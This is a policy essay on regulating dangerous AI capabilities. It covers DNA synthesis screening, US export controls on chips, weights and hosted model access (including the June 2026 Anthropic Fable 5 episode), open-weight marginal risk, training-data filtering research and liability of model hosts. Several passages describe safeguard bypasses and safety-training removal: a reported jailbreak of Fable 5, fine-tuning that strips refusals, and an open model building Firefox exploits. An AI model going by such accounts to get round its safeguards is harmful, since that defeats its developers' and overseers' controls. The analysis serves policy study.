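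The experiment also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Even a high success rate would not have shown that a beginner could make a virus alone. The trial did not test trained biologists, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

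The trial does show that a model with a high score on a written biology test may help a beginner less than the score suggests. A regulator could not treat such a score as proof that a newer model is dangerous, or use a trial of older models to declare it safe. It would need new trials, which are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released another model before this trial's eight weeks were over.

### Screening DNA orders

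Anyone who wants to build an organism from a computer design needs physical DNA or RNA. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. In the mid-2000s, screening software became available for companies to use voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, now have a common screening procedure.

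The US government made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that they complied. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that system. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will set standards for screening and verify that screeners meet them. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Recipients of federal life sciences money will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from listed suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

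The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Approved machines must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The penalties resemble those in the July policy. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

DNA suppliers are easier to supervise than the users of AI models, because there are far fewer of them and each order leaves a record. Screening also does not depend on whether an AI model produced the design, or which one. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, which is the same gap as in the July policy. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut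 competitors that do. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money it may not receive.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole US market, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants lawmakers to combine them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported mandatory screening. They gave up little by doing so, because the duties would fall mainly on other companies. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and a law would protect them from rivals that skip the checks.

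Even a universal rule would leave gaps. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a customer could split purchases among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has also warned that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by an AI model, because those sequences may not resemble anything on a list.

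Publishing the list of approved suppliers may also help malicious buyers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes a biosecurity funder's goal that more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. The funder also wants to keep malicious buyers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but malicious buyers could seek out companies missing from it. Requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict.

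The UK Government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is advisory and contains no equivalent purchasing condition. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which will bind suppliers only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the US market. Suppliers that don't sell there would not have this incentive.

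## Export licences for chips, model weights and model access

The Dutch government treated Ron Fouchier's influenza paper as an export because it would carry controlled information out of the EU. American officials have applied the same kind of law to AI, restricting chips in 2022 and writing a rule for model weights in 2025. For 18 days in June 2026, they also required licences before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Export law developed around things that cross borders, so it fits chip shipments better than answers from a model that stays on an American server.

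### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. An exporter checks whether an item is on the list of controlled items, which includes advanced AI chips, and then whether its destination requires a licence. A chip that can go to Germany without a licence needs one for China, which is under a US arms embargo. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications.

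American export rules still apply to an item after its first sale. A company in Singapore that resells a controlled chip to a buyer in China is making a "re-export", and an owner in Malaysia who passes one to a new user within the country is making an "in-country transfer". Both can require an American licence. The rules also cover many chips made in foreign factories that use American technology.

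Other rules depend on what the buyer will do with the item. An item that normally needs no licence may need one if the exporter knows that it will help to build weapons of mass destruction, or that it will go to the military intelligence service of certain countries. An exporter also counts as knowing if it is aware that either is highly probable, so it cannot escape these rules by ignoring obvious warnings.

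An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

BIS can also inform a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence. These "is informed" letters are private and take effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. Speed and secrecy help because a buyer with months of warning could stock up, but secrecy also prevents other companies from learning what the government expects.

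### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. A great many chips have still reached China, even though few companies make them and their shipments are easy to count.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the quantity each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000.

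The combined estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light, which Epoch AI put at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the allegations are unproven. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China in the indictment.

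Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

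Sellers inside China face little legal risk because trading in the chips is not a crime there. American officials have to intercept the chips before they reach China, often after several resales in other countries.

US rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, so it did not have to smuggle them. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

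Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several connected sites.

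The rule applies to the chips themselves, so BIS did not have to declare that renting out computing power is an export. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

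Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. An exporter may therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian hospital group that has never dealt with China, but not to supply an American cloud company in the same city.

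Big data centres are easier to supervise than smugglers, since they are hard to hide and have to bill their customers. But a Chinese company can rent computing power through a subsidiary or a broker, so operators must trace who ultimately owns each customer. Checking that they do this will take staff. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

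The rule is public and has a stated threshold, which makes it fairer than a private letter. However, it took effect before the public could comment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case. Unusually, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

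### The AI Diffusion Rule

A rival that obtains a trained model's weights doesn't need the developer's chips or data. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the export of weights with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials reasoned that the weights are the part worth protecting because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The rule would have let the weights of the most advanced American models leave the country only under strict security.

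The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to any other country, with exceptions for trusted companies and destinations. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. A developer could have needed a licence to run the model on a server in Brazil, but not to answer a Brazilian customer from a server in Virginia, because the weights would have stayed in the US.

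The rule exempted open-weight models, because a licence cannot control who gets a file that anyone can download. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company abroad could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing them. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, however much computing power its training had used. This was sensible, since a foreign army that could not get the closed model would download the better open one. It also meant that a strong new open-weight model from any country could free some American models from control.

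Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, much of which concerned chips, including limits on how many could go to most countries. It remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule formally removed it and the list entry for model weights, so nobody knows how well licensing weights would have worked.

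### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against its use for hacking, but limited Mythos 5 to organisations in the Project Glasswing programme, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards.

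Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. People who described the call to Fortune (2026) said Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but stressed that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies', were a concern.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

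At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone.

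David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the control and hoped to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks considered the failure serious because it gave users the working abilities of a "cyber weapon", and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the department.

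Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller failure. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government, but had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. In its view, the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It argued that no company can make perfect safeguards, and that recalling models over narrow failures would stop nearly all releases.

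Both sides agree that somebody got past the safeguards, but they disagree about how much that person could do afterwards. Anthropic's statement came out before Sacks's post and does not address the alleged refusal to fix the fault. Each side also had reasons to slant its account. Anthropic was defending a product with hundreds of millions of users. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Independent testers could have settled much of the argument by comparing Fable with those rivals, but without such a test outsiders cannot tell which account is nearer the truth.

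On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. An annex to the second letter listed organisations that could use Mythos 5, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

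Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable returned with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, sent some ordinary coding and debugging requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government access to future models and their safeguards before release, share information about bypasses and misuse, and provide resources for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is.

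These may not all have been formal conditions. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new filters do not show whose account was right, because Anthropic may have repaired a serious weakness or may have accepted stricter filters to get its product back.

The letter achieved its immediate aim within hours because both models were hosted. But this required cutting off people who posed no danger, including the American users whom the order did not cover. People who defend computer networks also lost a useful tool.

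### Whether an answer is an export

The government cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

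Neither provision fits the "is informed" letter well. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. The provision on emerging technology comes with procedures, and Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for such a letter.

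Even if the department could control the models, it would have to show that using one is an export. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to check a contract. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the lawyer receives a few paragraphs of text without seeing the model's design or source code.

BIS's earlier advice supports the lawyer's view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, provided they cannot download it and receive no controlled technology. BIS has never withdrawn these opinions, and many cloud companies rely on them.

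The deemed export rule probably does not help the government either, because it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. The government might answer that a foreign laboratory can use a model's replies to train an imitation. But the rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, and the possibility of copying a model through its replies seems no closer to a release.

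The government has a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because giving them the file probably releases technology. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein also suggests a better argument for restricting users. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to build controlled software for attacking networks, the explanation might count as technology, and the user has certainly received it. On this theory, BIS could control dangerous answers without treating every conversation as an export.

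The theory does not justify what Lutnick did, however. Advice on a contract is not technology in this sense, so to block the Toronto lawyer, the government would have to argue that Fable's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models rather than any type of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. The most convincing reading of current law is that some answers may be exports but ordinary use of a hosted model is not.

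The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still in a Senate committee in August.

Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still have to show that a model is an item it can control. The bill also gives companies no way to challenge the Secretary's finding. Other bills that deal more directly with AI would explicitly let officials block dangerous models.

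The First Amendment raises a separate problem. EFF, the digital rights group that backed Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, argues that controls on AI models threaten free expression in the same way. It also objects to officials imposing them on one company without clear standards. The comparison with Bernstein's case is imperfect because he wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic was keeping its weights private. The users have a better claim because they lost access to the model's answers. Foreign users abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but those living in the US do.

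The government could reply that it was restricting a hacking tool rather than ideas. Under the approach in *Junger*, it would have to show that it had burdened no more speech than necessary. That would be hard because the order stopped a foreign student in Boston from using Fable to edit an essay.

A court may not decide any of this soon. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform that depended on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argues that the department exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relies on an exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law, but the Act has no equivalent. The Act also exempts export decisions from the usual form of judicial review, so Legion cannot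 win just by showing that the order was unreasonable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the court appears not to have ruled on the merits. The government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide, which is how Fouchier's case ended in the Netherlands. Legion could answer that the department might impose such controls again, since Lutnick had reserved the right to revise the requirements and Kessler defended the method in July.

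### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was already limiting access to its best hacking models before the government intervened. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on a similar basis.

Glasswing selects users by who they are and what they need the model for, which is a better guide to danger than nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Lutnick's order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while excluding a German who maintains hospital software. Glasswing is also much easier to run, because Anthropic can check a limited number of organisations before giving them access and cut one off without affecting the rest.

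The programme still lets a private company decide who gets an important defensive tool. Large firms such as Microsoft and Google are partners, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no way to get access and nobody to appeal to. Anthropic can also change the terms when its commercial interests change. The protection lasts only until somebody else releases a similar model.

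The 26 June letter gave the government a part in this kind of selection, because only the organisations in Lutnick's annex could now use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did this at the government's request and described it as a short-term step.

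An executive order from early June set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's procedure. This threat may persuade companies to cooperate, but it makes the system less voluntary than it looks, and no court has confirmed that BIS has this power.

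## Open-weight models and the sites that host them

Project Glasswing and the June order both relied on Anthropic's control of its own servers. Nobody has that control over a model once people have downloaded it. The strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which most American rules don't reach. A law can still apply to a developer before release, to a website that hosts the weights, or to somebody who modifies them.

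### Why release is permanent

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o because it hosted the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone use it and does not see what people do with their copies.

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline certain requests and leaves information about weapons or hacking in the weights. Further training can remove this safeguard, usually within a few hundred small adjustments to the weights.

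Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly describes the safeguards on recent open-weight models as barely an obstacle.

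Developers have good reason to wait when a test result is unclear, because they can publish a model later but cannot take it back once it is published. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 to finish safety work, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai has since published the weights.

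### Marginal risk

Permanence alone does not show that a release is harmful, since textbooks are also hard to recall. The usual test is marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. Some harm is usually likely even without publication, because a criminal may use an older model, get past the safeguards of a hosted one, or hire an expert. The estimate of harm with publication should also subtract the harm from attacks that defenders prevent by using the new model.

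When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can appear in its public source code before users receive the update. An attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix and use it against people still waiting for the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 do this work. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

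Skilled specialists could already carry out such attacks, so publishing GLM-5.3 did not create the danger. It made the attacks cheaper and possible for less skilled people, and no provider is monitoring for them. But an attack still needs a victim who visits the attacker's website before updating Firefox, and committing a crime takes more than a working exploit. Firefox's developers could also shorten the wait for updates, which would protect users against human experts as well as models. The added risk is real but limited, and it probably comes mostly from attackers with some money and little expertise.

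People disagree about how much harm such models have done overall. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked, whereas the podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it.

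A wave of serious software flaws, known as "Black October", then came to light. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The evidence so far fits Lambert's view better than Wiblin's, but it is weak because it covers only a month or two, victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and open-weight models leave no central record of use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one known case, in which somebody used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

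The marginal risk test can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Once GLM-5.3 is public, another model of the same ability adds almost no risk, and a slightly better one adds only a little. Every developer in a long series of releases could truthfully say that its own model made hardly any difference, even though together the releases added a lot of risk. The AI Diffusion Rule had this problem because it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. A regulator could reduce the problem by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

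### What people gain from open weights

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its own work and pay only for the computing power. It can also rely on its copy, because the developer cannot change or withdraw it. In June 2026, everyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model in one evening after a letter from the Commerce Secretary. They could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

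Open models also tend to be cheap. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on security tasks that both models could solve every time. At the lower price, a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and isn't part of Project Glasswing can afford to search it for flaws, and so can an attacker.

Open weights also help competition. Three days after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies host the model and compete to serve those customers. Open weights help researchers too, who need them to answer some questions about how a model works and how easily its safeguards can be removed. AISI uses open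 weights in some of its safety research.

The most important argument for open weights is that if a few companies hold all the capable models, those companies and any government that can pressure them have the power to decide who may use the models and for what. The users who lost access to Fable 5 had no hearing. Open weights make such exclusion difficult, including when it would be unjust. Dean Ball of OpenAI disagrees and has warned that a world dominated by open models could become "full AI communism". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question because it earns most of its money from closed models.

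Openness spreads power less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, has about three trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so most people will rent it from a company that can read their prompts. Smaller models do catch up fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. But only companies with very large budgets can train the leading open models, and those companies may stop publishing them whenever it no longer suits them.

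### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that cannot control a model after release could try to publish one that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

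The filter looked for terms that another AI model had collected from about 24,000 relevant documents. The researchers deleted every document in the main training set that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4 per cent of the total. They filtered the data for the final stage of training in two ways. The strict version deleted every flagged document, while the milder one passed them to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

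The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model could not compare the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

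The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, while earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps or fewer. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard called circuit breaking.

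An attack of this size is inexpensive. This one took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run many more. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. The researchers point out that a person who can search for such passages may not need the model much. An agent that finds and combines many of them could still save an amateur a lot of work.

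The models were also small, handled only text and were much weaker than the open models people use. It is uncertain whether a far larger model could infer the missing facts from the other biology in its training data. Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to insult people does not depend on any particular fact. Hacking may be harder to filter than virology because it relies on ordinary programming skills that customers want.

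Moonshot tried something similar with a commercial model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Cutting the data could limit the hacking skills the model gained in later training but not remove those Kimi K3 already had, so it should be a much weaker safeguard than filtering the data from the start.

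A law could require developers to filter their data, as the proposed biological data levels would do at the source. Requiring developers to disclose how they filter would be a less burdensome first step. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so outsiders could not tell a serious effort from a token one.

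### When a toolmaker answers for its users

American copyright law has the longest record of dealing with products that some customers misuse. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled that Sony could sell the recorder knowing that some buyers would infringe copyright, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

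Grokster's file-sharing program had lawful uses too, but the company lost its copyright case in 2005. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* lists the evidence that Grokster wanted its users to infringe: the company marketed to known infringers, built no filter, and ran a business that depended on infringement.

Cox Communications, an internet provider, was a carrier rather than a toolmaker. Over about two years it received more than 163,000 notices identifying subscribers who seemed to be sharing music illegally, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Cox had a system for warning, suspending and eventually disconnecting subscribers, but the record companies thought it was doing too little, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

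The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026, holding that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service is tailored to it, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. All nine justices agreed on the result, but seven of them seemingly also rejected an older rule under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough, as Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept other forms of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

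If a developer publishes a general image model and some users make pictures of a studio's cartoon characters, the developer is in much the same position as Sony, because the model has many lawful uses. Repeated complaints from the studio would not change that after *Cox*. A developer that advertised the model as a way to get the characters without paying would be closer to Grokster. Someone who fine-tuned the model to draw only those characters might have made a tool tailored to infringement. Weak safeguards alone would probably not prove intent, since Grokster's lack of a filter was only part of the evidence.

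*Cox* covers only copyright liability for what users do. It does not decide whether a developer infringes copyright by training on protected works, settle negligence claims, or prevent a legislature from banning a tool, as Britain and the EU have done with nudification software. A court hearing a negligence claim could also find it important that a developer chooses what its model learns and how carefully to test it, whereas Cox did not design the songs that crossed its network. However, an open-weight developer cannot cut off a user after release, as Cox could at any time, so a negligence rule would have to judge the developer on the care it took before release.

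### Model hosts

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than 900,000 models, according to a figure cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Many of these seem to be modified versions of other models. Civitai specialises in image models.

A host can read a model's name and description and look at its sample pictures, but it cannot tell from the weights what the model is for, and running every upload to find out would be expensive. It therefore relies heavily on labels and complaints. It can easily find a model named after an actress, but not one with a meaningless name whose maker shares the link in a private chat.

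Payment companies have sometimes pushed sites to act sooner than the law has. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor over sexual content. A few days later it banned models and images of real people, citing its payment partners and new laws, including the Take It Down Act. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder for casual visitors to find, but organised users had saved copies and could upload them elsewhere.

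Payment companies can be effective at controlling harm because every commercial site needs them. But they don't have to hear from the person whose work is removed, and a processor that wants to avoid trouble may object to lawful sexual art as well as to abuse. EU law is fairer in this respect because it requires a host to give the uploader reasons for a removal.

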